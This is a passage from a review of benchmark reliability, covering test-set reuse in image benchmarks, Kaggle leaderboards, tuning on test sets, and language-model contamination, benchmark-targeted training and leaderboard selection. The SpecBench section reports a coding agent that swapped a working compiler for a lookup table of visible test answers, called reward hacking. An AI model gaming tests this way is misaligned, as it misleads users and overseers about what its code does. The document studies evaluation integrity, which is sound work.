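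$$\text{CIFAR-10: } A_{\text{new}}\approx1.69\,A_{\text{old}}-72.7 \qquad\quad \text{ImageNet: } A_{\text{new}}\approx1.11\,A_{\text{old}}-20.2$$

The team tested several explanations for the CIFAR-10 drop, and none explained much of it. Sampling error was about 1.2 points either way. About 800 of the 10,000 old test pictures were near-copies of other CIFAR-10 pictures, which could account for one point at most. Retuning the hyperparameters of VGG, a standard image network, on the new pictures raised its accuracy only from 85.3 to 85.8 per cent. Adding half of the new pictures to the training data raised its accuracy from 84.9 to between 85.1 and 85.4 per cent, although a thousand extra pictures among 50,000 could not have changed much.

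### Which gap explains the drop

On CIFAR-10, the latest models lost the least accuracy on the new test set, even though they followed the most tuning on the old one. Cutout, a training method that blanks out part of each picture, raised one network's score by only 0.12 points on the old test set but by about 1.5 points on the new one. Overfitting to the old test set could not have produced this pattern, though the 1.5-point figure is imprecise because the new test set has only 2,000 pictures.

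The stable order also makes the CIFAR-10 drop poor evidence that researchers use the test set as a validation set, although Gencoglu and colleagues interpreted it that way. Researchers may well do this, but a change in the data explains the drop better.

Recht and colleagues also stress that the slopes are above 1, so that each point gained on the old test set brought more than a point on the new one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because percentages are compressed near 100. In a simple model that they propose, every picture has a difficulty and every network has a skill. If the new pictures are harder by a fixed amount and vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, then

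$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}})=\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{old}})-c,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the standard bell curve back into a position on it, and $c$ is the same for every network. Their published accuracies give these values:

| Benchmark and model | Old (%) | New (%) | Drop (points) | Shift $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features (not a deep network) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 0.45 |
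| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 0.36 |

On CIFAR-10 the shift is nearly constant, so slightly harder images are enough to produce the slope of 1.69. On ImageNet the shift rises a little with accuracy. If the best model had shifted only as much as AlexNet, it would have scored about 73.7 per cent instead of 72.2. The ImageNet results could therefore include a point or so of adaptive overfitting, although other differences between old and new networks could explain that gap just as well.

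Small changes in how the team chose the pictures had a far larger effect. For each ImageNet picture, Recht and colleagues recorded the selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who accepted its label. On average, the models lost 11.8 points on the main test set, which matched the selection frequencies of the old one. They lost 3.2 points on a second set, limited to pictures with a frequency of at least 70 per cent, and gained 2.1 on a third, made of the most frequently selected pictures. All three sets came from the same pool of Flickr photographs, and the team had checked the labels by hand.

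### A selection effect in the replication

The main test set was supposed to match the old one in selection frequency, but *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that it did not, because about ten workers per picture give only a noisy measurement. If eight out of ten accept a picture, it may be a clear example of its class or a poorer one that happened to get lenient workers. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their pictures once, so poor pictures are rarer there than among raw Flickr results. Matching on the noisy measurement therefore lets too many poor pictures into the new set. Reporting the best of many models causes a similar problem, because the best score partly reflects luck.

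Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a simple model, in which people accept an average ImageNet picture 60 per cent of the time and an average Flickr picture 50 per cent of the time. With ten workers per picture, the "matched" test set is equivalent to a mixture of 71 per cent ImageNet-quality pictures and 29 per cent unfiltered Flickr pictures. Adding workers would shrink the Flickr share but never reduce it to zero.

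They then showed each real picture to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the old test set and 80.7 per cent for the new one, although the new set had been slightly ahead in the original measurements. Reweighting the new pictures to match the old ones on these new selection frequencies cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. A statistical model that also corrected for the remaining noise cut it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. About 8 of the 11.7 points therefore came from the way the replication selected its pictures. The effect also appeared in the original team's data, where the drop grew from 12 to 14 points with five workers per picture instead of ten.

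This correction leaves only 3.6 points of the drop to be explained by adaptive overfitting and any other differences between the datasets. But it also lowers the slope from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so the new data no longer show that later models gained more on fresh pictures. The data are consistent with later models having kept all of their gains or lost up to 8 per cent of them.

Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that tuning could have inflated every model's score by the same amount. Comparing slopes cannot exclude this, because it would change neither the models' order nor the slope. To rule it out, they say, researchers would need old and new test sets drawn at random from one collection.

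### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's competitions have almost this design. The organisers shuffle the test examples and divide them into a public and a private part. Participants submit predictions for all the examples without knowing which part each belongs to. They see only their public scores during the competition and learn their private scores at the end. The split is usually random, so there is no distribution gap, and the difference between a model's two scores estimates the adaptivity gap plus sampling error.

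Researchers used to think these differences were large. In 2014, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* cited Kaggle as "clear evidence" that reusing a test set leads to overfitting. In 2019, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little sign of it. The result was less clear for the top submissions, which had probably adapted most to the public scores, but any overfitting there was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that this finding left its authors "deeply surprised".

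Part of the earlier impression may have come from watching ranks instead of scores. Kaggle's users follow the "shake-up" in ranks between the public and private leaderboards, which can be large. But when hundreds of teams have nearly equal scores, sampling error alone is enough to reorder them.

A few competitions had large differences, and the study traced most of these to something other than adaptivity. In one, participants decoded recordings of brain activity from seven people, and the organisers had put different people in the public and private parts, which created a distribution gap. Others had tiny test sets. One had 209 examples in each part, so even an untuned model with a true accuracy of 80 per cent would typically have shown a difference of about four points. Another had 400 public and 100 private examples and received 3,528 submissions.

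This is the best evidence that ordinary reuse does little harm, because it separates the two gaps by design and covers many kinds of data and models. It does not cover regression, where models predict a quantity instead of a class.

### Similar models make similar mistakes

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, explain that the inflation is so small partly because networks tend to get the same pictures wrong. They compared 66 ImageNet networks in pairs. On average, two networks were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of the pictures. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the figure would have been 62 per cent.

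Two networks' scores differ only because of the pictures that exactly one of them gets right. If two equally accurate networks differ in this way on a share $d$ of the $n$ test pictures, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{d/n}$ from chance alone. With 50,000 pictures, that is 0.28 points for networks whose mistakes are unrelated ($d=0.38$) and 0.17 points for the networks that researchers have built ($d=0.15$). A team that picks the best of several such networks therefore gains over a third less from chance than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. Mania and colleagues found that networks' mistakes also stayed highly similar throughout large automated searches on CIFAR-10.

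Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet while keeping every score within one point of the truth, with 95 per cent confidence. The ordinary union bound allows about 257,000 models fixed in advance, and accounting for the similarity between models allows roughly four times as many. This improvement is modest because the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. They think similarity is one of several explanations that probably work together, including the large number of classes and researchers' habit of reacting only to new records.

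### Tuning on the test set on purpose

In these studies, nobody knew how much tuning on the test data had taken place, but Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) controlled the amount in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They first document that the practice is common, which supports Gencoglu and colleagues' suspicion about researchers' habits. The official test labels are often secret, as they are for ImageNet and for GLUE, a collection of language tasks, so many teams tune on the public validation set and also report their results on it. The official ImageNet example for the PyTorch library keeps whichever version of the network scores best on that set. The code for three well-known image models labels the set "test" in its output. RoBERTa is a successor to the language model BERT, and on GLUE its developers kept only the version with the highest validation accuracy and reported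 its score on the same data.

The experiment used five datasets: CIFAR-10; MNIST-1D, a simplified version of handwritten digits; and three GLUE tasks. RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another, MRPC whether two sentences mean the same, and CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. For each dataset the team took eight architectures and ran the following procedure 30 times per architecture:

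1. Draw a training set at random from the pooled data, and split the examples left over into a validation set and a test set of equal size.
2. Train 30 networks with randomly chosen hyperparameters, including the random seed.
3. Pick one network by its validation accuracy and one by its test accuracy, and compare their test accuracies.

This required 36,000 networks. Let $\lambda_{\text{val}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ be the settings that win on each set. The measured gap is

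$$\Delta=A_{\text{test}}(\lambda_{\text{test}})-A_{\text{test}}(\lambda_{\text{val}}).$$

The gap can never be negative, because $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ is by definition the best of the 30 on the test set. Test-tuning was therefore nearly guaranteed to raise scores on every benchmark, and the interesting question is by how much. Since the validation and test sets are interchangeable halves of the same leftover data, neither rule picks truly better networks on average, so the average gap is entirely inflation.

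The table shows that inflation in percentage points, averaged over the eight architectures, with the range in brackets. For comparison, it also shows the inflation expected if all 30 networks had been equally good and made unrelated mistakes, and the typical standard deviation of an honestly tuned score between runs.

| Dataset | Test examples | Measured inflation | Equal models, unrelated mistakes | Spread between runs |
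|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 (0.72–1.56) | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 (0.08–0.18) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.80 (1.26–2.81) | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 (0.99–1.58) | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 (0.20–0.85) | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Actual inflation was about a quarter to a half of what the simplest theory predicts, because these networks share mistakes and differ in quality. On CIFAR-10 the gap was zero in 48 per cent of runs, nearly always because both rules had picked the same network. Much of the difference between datasets comes from the size of the test set. Tuning on the test set inflates results far more with 500 test examples than with 10,000.

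Fregonara and colleagues emphasise that the inflation was smaller than the spread between runs for 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and dataset. This comparison is a fair guide to the size of the inflation, but it makes test-tuning look somewhat less harmful than it is. Test-tuning only ever raises scores, so averaging over many papers does not remove its effect as it does for random variation, which lowers scores as often as it raises them.

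They also tested the chosen CIFAR-10 networks on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set. Networks picked by validation accuracy scored 86.16 per cent and those picked by test accuracy 86.12, so the advantage had vanished, as it should if it was pure inflation. The same figures also bear on the cause of the original drop. The networks picked by validation accuracy had averaged 93.9 per cent on held-out CIFAR-10 pictures that had played no part in their tuning, and they still lost 7.7 points on the rebuilt set. Tuning on the test set had added 0.12. (Earlier researchers had developed these architectures partly on CIFAR-10's test pictures, so the 7.7 points may contain a little older adaptivity.)

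### When only one side tunes on the test set

The inflation matters most when a test-tuned model competes with honestly tuned ones. Fregonara and colleagues compared each architecture's test-tuned score with the validation-tuned scores of the other seven, and counted how many architectures overtook at least one rival as a result. They repeated the count with every architecture tuned on the test set. They also counted how many of the 28 possible pairs changed order within a single run:

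| Dataset | Overtaking when one side test-tunes (of 8) | Overtaking when all test-tune (of 8) | Pairs reordered by a new run, no test-tuning | Pairs reordered when all test-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 3 | 0 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| RTE | 5 | 0 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| MRPC | 5 | 1 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| CoLA | 4 | 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

With one-sided tuning, 18 of the 40 architectures gained at least one place, and the winner could change. On MNIST-1D, the third-placed architecture averaged 63.6 per cent when tuned without the test set and 64.8 per cent when tuned on it, which beat the 64.6 per cent that the leader averaged without test-set tuning. The runner-up could take first place in the same way on RTE and MRPC. Fregonara and colleagues also cite a 2026 audit by Koleiev and colleagues, in which a single model deliberately tuned on the test set reached the top ranks of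 leaderboards for predicting how the body handles drugs.

Tuning every architecture on the test set raised all the scores by similar amounts. The top architecture on each of the five datasets stayed on top, and the only changes in the rankings were two swaps between neighbours whose scores differed by far less than the spread between runs. These rankings come from averages over 30 runs, though, and most papers report one or a few. Within a single run, tuning every architecture on the test set changed the order of one to four pairs, about half as many as repeating the experiment on a new split of the data.

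Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers can reasonably compare test-tuned results if they disclose the tuning. The experiment supports this when each method gets the same number of tries, since every architecture had 30. A team that gives its own method 300 tries and the baseline three is closer to the one-sided case, even if it tunes both on the test set. The tries were also independent of one another. A person or program that studies each score before choosing the next settings could overfit more, and the majority-vote attack is an extreme example. Inflation remained small in one additional experiment with 100 tries, but its test set had 10,000 examples instead of 736, so it does not show how much the extra tries matter.

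### Lucky seeds and overtuned settings

The random seed is the easiest thing to select, because trying another one requires no new idea. Fregonara and colleagues report that Picard (2021) trained image networks with up to 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The scores varied little on average, but it was easy to find seeds that did much better or worse than the rest. This is consistent with chance, since the best of 10,000 draws from a bell curve lies almost four standard deviations above the mean. The ImageNet scores of D'Amour and colleagues' 50 ResNets had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so choosing the best of 10,000 such networks would add only about 0.4 points, though that can be enough to claim a new record on a crowded benchmark. In Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, the seed accounted for 16 to 28 per cent of the total importance that their analysis assigned to the hyperparameters,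 so lucky seeds were only part of the inflation.

A hyperparameter search can also go wrong when the team never touches the test set. A team that tries many settings on a small validation set may choose ones that fit the quirks of that set and do worse on new data than settings it tried earlier. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer call this overtuning. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), they reanalysed a large collection of searches and found no overtuning in about 60 per cent of them. According to Bertran and colleagues, overtuning in the rest was usually mild, but sometimes the chosen settings did worse than the defaults.

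Overtuning produces a worse model than the search could have found, though a clean test set will still measure its performance accurately. Tuning on the test set had a different effect in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, where the test-tuned networks were as good as the others on average and only their scores were too high. Better validation reduces overtuning. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* found much less of it when the search used repeated cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the validation set and the whole process runs five times with different splits.

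### Stable rankings on similar data

The rebuilt test sets, Kaggle's private scores and the random splits all use new data that resemble the old data as closely as possible. This makes them good tests for adaptive overfitting, but it also means that a stable ranking on them gives no information about performance on very different data. The background network in the cow example would keep its two-point lead on a rebuilt test set or a private leaderboard, but would still misclassify nearly every cow on sand.

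## Language models: leaked tests, benchmark-targeted training and chosen variants

When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set, they knew which pictures the networks had trained on, but for most large language models only the developer could know what the training data contained. These models first train on a large share of the public web, which includes the popular benchmarks, often with their answers. Developers then train the model further on material they choose and decide which version to release. The good record of the older image benchmarks is therefore only weak evidence that language model scores are reliable.

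### Three ways to a misleading score

Contamination means that a benchmark's test examples are in the training data, so a model can answer from memory. New questions written in the same way would reveal this, because they were not in the training data. Contamination widens the adaptivity gap discussed earlier.

In benchmark-targeted training, often called benchmaxxing, the developer trains a model on many examples with the same format or task type as the test, but not on the test examples themselves. The model gets better at that kind of question, including new ones. Its score is therefore accurate, and misleads only people who take it as a measure of something broader. To expose the problem, a tester has to change the form of the questions while keeping the skill they require, and the difference in scores is then a distribution gap.

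A developer can also test several versions privately and publish only the best score. A complete record of the tests would reveal this selection, and testing the published version again on new questions would show how much of its score was luck.

A common remedy is to keep the test questions secret. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that this closes only one of five routes to contamination, which they define broadly as any information about the answer that reaches a model by some route other than the ability being tested. Secrecy keeps the questions themselves out of the training data. It does not help if the examiners wrote the questions from published case reports that the model was trained on, or if the training data extend past the event that the model is supposed to predict. New questions may also follow an old template that the model has learned.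 An agent (a model that can use tools) may find the answer during the test, on the web or in the version history of the code it has to repair.

The last route depends on what the agent does in each test run, so a benchmark's makers cannot rule it out in advance, and someone has to check every run. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders look for such information in 41 documents, including model releases and evaluation papers. No document addressed all five routes. Only 13 per cent reported the elicitation budget, which is roughly how much prompting and how many attempts went into a score. Readers need this to judge how much selection could have inflated the score. The coders often disagreed, so these rates are rough.

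### Base models that recite their tests

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for contamination in four public base models. A base model has completed pretraining, the long first stage of learning to predict text, but not the later training that turns it into an assistant. Their test works as follows:

1. Show the model a few solved examples and then one question from the test set, as in an ordinary evaluation.
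2. Let it answer, but remove the rules that would normally stop it there.
3. Compare whatever it writes next with the rest of the test set, ignoring the question and examples that it was shown.

A base model prompted with questions from a test will continue the pattern with more questions in the same format. If the model was trained on the test, these may include real test questions that were not in the prompt, whereas an uncontaminated model has to make them up.

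Qin and colleagues counted a test example as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, with no differences except in capitals and spacing. For programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, and a different working program did not count. Earlier methods gave weaker evidence of leakage. Some researchers gave a model the first half of a test question and checked whether it could supply the second half, but a model may be able to guess the second half from the first. Others looked for text that the model predicted unusually well, which can happen without memorisation.

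They ran the test on 20 benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of examples that leaked on five of them:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
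| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, often recited the questions in the order of the test set. After one OpenBookQA question it wrote 15 more, 14 of which matched completely. It also reproduced a misspelling in HumanEval, "examble". A model could hardly do this unless the test file, or a copy of it, was in its training data. These results don't establish whether anyone put the file there on purpose, since an automatic web crawl could have collected it.

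A match is weaker evidence of contamination when a benchmark's questions resemble one another. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model that has seen one sentence can often write the other. All four models "leaked" 13 to 14 per cent of it, and Qin and colleagues do not count this as contamination. A model may also have memorised a question without reciting it in this test, so a result of zero does not prove that the data are clean.

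They then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked example marked wrong, which they call the Anti-Hack score. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6 per cent, and from first place to last. MiMo fell from 80.0 to 75.0, Hy3 from 79.9 to 78.6 and DeepSeek from 78.0 to 76.5. (About half a point of each loss comes from WinoGrande, which they left in the average.)

The reversal depends heavily on giving leaked examples no credit, since a model might have solved many of them anyway. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score drops from 100 to 3.7 per cent, although DeepSeek solved 76 per cent of the same problems with little sign of leakage. The published figures allow a fairer comparison. If a share $\ell$ of the questions leaked, and the model's accuracy is $a_{\text{leaked}}$ on those and $a_{\text{other}}$ on the rest, then

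$$\text{inflation}=\ell\,(a_{\text{leaked}}-a_{\text{other}}),$$

provided that the two groups of questions are equally difficult. On GPQA-Main, ERNIE got 118 of the 155 leaked questions right, or 76 per cent, and 147 of the other 293, or 50 per cent. That gives an inflation of about 9 points. Without it, ERNIE would score about 50 per cent, much like the other three models, which scored between 48 and 51.

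On GSM8K the same calculation gives accuracies of 92 and 87 per cent and an inflation of just under 5 points, while the Anti-Hack score is 74 points below the original. Averaged over all 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's accuracy on the examples it did not recite is about 84 per cent, which would keep it in first place. This figure may be too high, because some of those examples were probably in the training data too. When Qin and colleagues required only the question to match, not the options or answer, the leaked share of GPQA-Main rose from 35 to 45 per cent. The study therefore shows that ERNIE's training data contained much of several test sets, but not that ERNIE is the weakest of the four, which would have to be tested with new questions.

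### Agents that know the hidden rules

Contamination can also enter after pretraining. In the benchmark Terminal-Bench, agents complete tasks on a computer and hidden tests check the results. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The tests require each voice to stay within a certain range, but the task's instructions do not mention ranges. When Qin and colleagues asked Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges.

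This experiment repeated one by Schaeffer and Räuker (2026). During normal task solving, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included hidden requirements on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When prompted to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included them on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for Kimi K3. Another model counted these cases, and some hidden rules are guessable. For example, a model trained on harmony textbooks could produce sensible vocal ranges without having seen the rules.

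In another experiment, cited by Qin and colleagues, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the new model kept applying the old rule. Guessing explains this poorly, because a model that had only guessed the rule would presumably have dropped it when the task contradicted it. Qin and colleagues still describe the evidence at this stage of training as mostly about benchmark-targeted training, with some traces of leaked tests.

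### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of programming ability after OpenAI released it in August 2024. It contains 500 real bug reports from public Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. Software engineers had removed faulty problems from an older version of the test to make this one. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, for reasons given in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

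One reason was that many tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three although the description covers only one.

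The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to problems that OpenAI picked because a model kept failing them, and faulty tests are one cause of repeated failure. The audit found flaws in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 per cent, and the problems that OpenAI did not audit may contain more. Flaws at this rate matter a great deal near the top of the scale, because a model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9. They may not matter much for most other purposes, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, considers the benchmark's error rate relatively low.

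The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. GPT-5 had the solutions and 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorised. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 could have given answers away in its questions, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints. The procedure looked for the worst examples, and OpenAI does not say how many problems each model had memorised. The results are good evidence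 of exposure but do not show how many points it added.

The two defects make each other worse. A capable programmer will usually fail a test that accepts only one function name, while a model that remembers the original repair will pass. Faulty problems normally lower everyone's score, but on a leaked benchmark they also favour the models that have seen the most of it.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning revealed fewer and milder cases of memorisation. But Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, audited SWE-bench Pro and reports that its graders had a false positive rate of 8 per cent and a false negative rate of 25 per cent.

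### Are changed tasks simply harder?

Benchmark-targeted training leaves no evidence as direct as a model reciting a test question, so researchers change the questions and check whether the score drops. In an early example, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new arithmetic problems written to imitate GSM8K. Some models did worse on the new problems, which suggests they may have been exposed to the old ones. The design resembles Recht and colleagues' rebuilt image tests, and both can miss training aimed at the style of a benchmark, because a model drilled on thousands of problems in the GSM8K style, for example, will do well on both GSM8K and GSM1k.

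MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo (2026), changes the tasks themselves. It starts from Datacurve's benchmark DeepSWE, which, according to Epoch AI, contains 113 programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch and never added to the public projects. That limits contamination. Lo and Lo altered the requirements or the starting code of 89 of these tasks, for example by demanding lowercase file names, and updated the tests to match. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models:

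| Tasks | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original (% solved) | 75.8 | 83.8 |
| Changed (% solved) | 62.5 | 68.0 |
| Drop (points) | 13.3 | 15.8 |

The models may have overfitted to particular benchmarks, but the changed tasks could also be harder. An additional requirement is another that a model can fail to meet, and an altered starting point may need a longer repair.

The bell-curve conversion from the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test provides a rough check. If the changed tasks are harder by a fixed amount, both models should shift by the same distance $c$. DeepSeek shifts by 0.38 and Kimi by 0.52. If difficulty explained DeepSeek's entire drop, Kimi should have scored about 73 per cent on the changed tasks, but it scored 68. With only 89 tasks, the standard error of each score can be as large as four or five points, so this difference could easily be chance. The results are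 equally compatible with harder tasks and no targeting, and with both models having trained for DeepSWE to a similar extent.

Even a clear difference between models would not be conclusive, because harder tasks do not affect all models equally. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition deliberately made its benchmark harder, with reference solutions that change 89 per cent more lines of code on average. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6 per cent on the old version to 45.5 on the new one, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0 to 23.9. SWE-2 scored above Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon on the old version but below both on the new one. Its training may have suited the old tasks, or it may cope badly with large ones, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone.

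A comparison group would help, either models finished before DeepSWE existed or human programmers. If the comparison group also loses 13 to 16 points on the changed tasks, the changes made the tasks harder. If it loses 3, targeting becomes the more likely explanation for the newer models' drop. Angulo and colleagues recommend that testers fix the set of changes before scoring anything, choose changes that don't affect the required skill, such as new names and numbers, and report both scores with their uncertainty. Fixing the changes in advance also prevents a tester from trying many alterations and publishing the one with the largest drop.

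### Visible and hidden tests for coding agents

Targeting can also happen while a model is working. A programmer who gives an agent a set of tests and asks for code that passes them has provided a benchmark for the agent to aim at. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the result on 30 large programming tasks, from a small data-format reader to an operating system kernel. The agent gets a full written specification and visible tests that check one feature at a time. Hidden tests then check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

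$$\Delta=s_{\text{visible}}-s_{\text{hidden}}$$

Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Their scores on the hidden tests varied much more, and for Anthropic's Claude Code the average gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points. Gaps tended to be larger for weaker models and for larger programs. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

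One run shows how selecting programs by their scores on visible tests can discard the better one. OpenAI's Codex agent was asked to write a C compiler under a search procedure that keeps several candidate programs and develops whichever does best on those tests. The agent first produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers.

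| Candidate | Visible tests passed (%) | Hidden tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 53 | 43 |
| Lookup table | 97 | 0 |

The search procedure chose the lookup table. This is the extreme form of using a test set as a validation set. The table is a long description with room for the test examples, unlike the short training recipes in Arora and Zhang's bound.

Such tricks were rare. More often, the agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", the usual name for scoring well on a measure while missing its purpose, but they also say that the database agent was not deliberately cheating. Combining features may just be difficult. The hidden tests add no new requirements, and a reference program passes them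 all, so the tasks are possible, but the hidden tests may still be harder than the visible ones.

They partly separated these explanations by adding tests of combined features to the visible set. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been able to combine features there but had lacked a reason to. On the compiler task the gap rose by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed. For those tasks, much of the gap probably reflects a lack of ability. In either case, the visible tests would mislead a user who relied on them.

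### Private variants at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed list of questions to leak. Visitors to the site type in whatever they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. If two models have ratings $r_A$ and $r_B$, the first should win a share of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_B-r_A)/400}}$$

of their contests, so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64 per cent.

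In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the Arena had allowed a few companies to test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in a single month before it released its Llama 4 models. In their simulation, a company that tests ten versions and publishes the best gains about 100 points.

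How misleading this is depends on where the 100 points come from. Suppose each private version takes part in 3,000 contests. Near an even win rate, the standard error of a rating is about $347/\sqrt{3000}$, or 6 points, so the best of ten equally good versions would gain about 10 points from luck. Luck alone would yield 100 points only if each version had about 30 contests. With 3,000 contests, a gain of that size requires versions that really differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of around 65 points.

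Most of such a gain would survive a new round of voting, since voters do prefer the chosen version. The larger problem is the comparison between companies, because a provider that may enter only one version competes with the best of a rival's 27. One-sided tuning on the test set changed the ranking of architectures in a similar way in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment. Singh and colleagues also point out that nothing guaranteed that the model on the leaderboard was the one the company offered to its users.

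Companies with many models on the site also collect more of its questions and votes, which they can use for training. Google and OpenAI had received an estimated 19 and 20 per cent of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had received 30 per cent between them. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style questions. The model trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of comparisons, and the one trained on a mixture with 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent. This is stronger evidence about benchmark-targeted training than the MaxxBench comparison, because the researchers controlled the training data and kept the test the same. The gain on Arena-style questions is real, but the experiment does not establish how much of it would carry over to other uses.

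Many of the study's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. They disclose this, and say they began to investigate when one of their own models seemed to appear in too few contests. They told the organisers in November 2024, and the next month the Arena published a policy of showing all models at a consistent rate, but Singh and colleagues report that differences continued. They accept that there are good reasons for private testing. Their main recommendations are that the Arena should permanently publish every result, including those of private versions, and limit each provider to a small number of versions at a time, such as three. Readers could then calculate how much of the best score is due to the number of attempts. A published record would be less useful on leaderboards with many criteria, where Allouah and Duchi found many more ways for a model to rank as best.

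### Unpublished calculations and open problems

If leaked tests and benchmark-targeted training explained most of what language models can do, the models should score far lower on problems with no published solution. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in theoretical physics in *TheoPhysEval*. They asked specialists for the hardest problems they could devise that had a definite answer, could not be guessed and had no published solution. The 50 problems range from fluid flow to black holes, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less.

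OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web and run programs, and 46 without the web. Claude Opus 5.5 also solved 46 without the web. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 49 out of 50 runs from about 89 to nearly 100 per cent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved only 54 per cent with web access and 50 per cent without, so the problems were not easy for every model. Chandra and colleagues had kept both the problems that agents could solve and those that agents failed, so the set was not a collection of known weaknesses.

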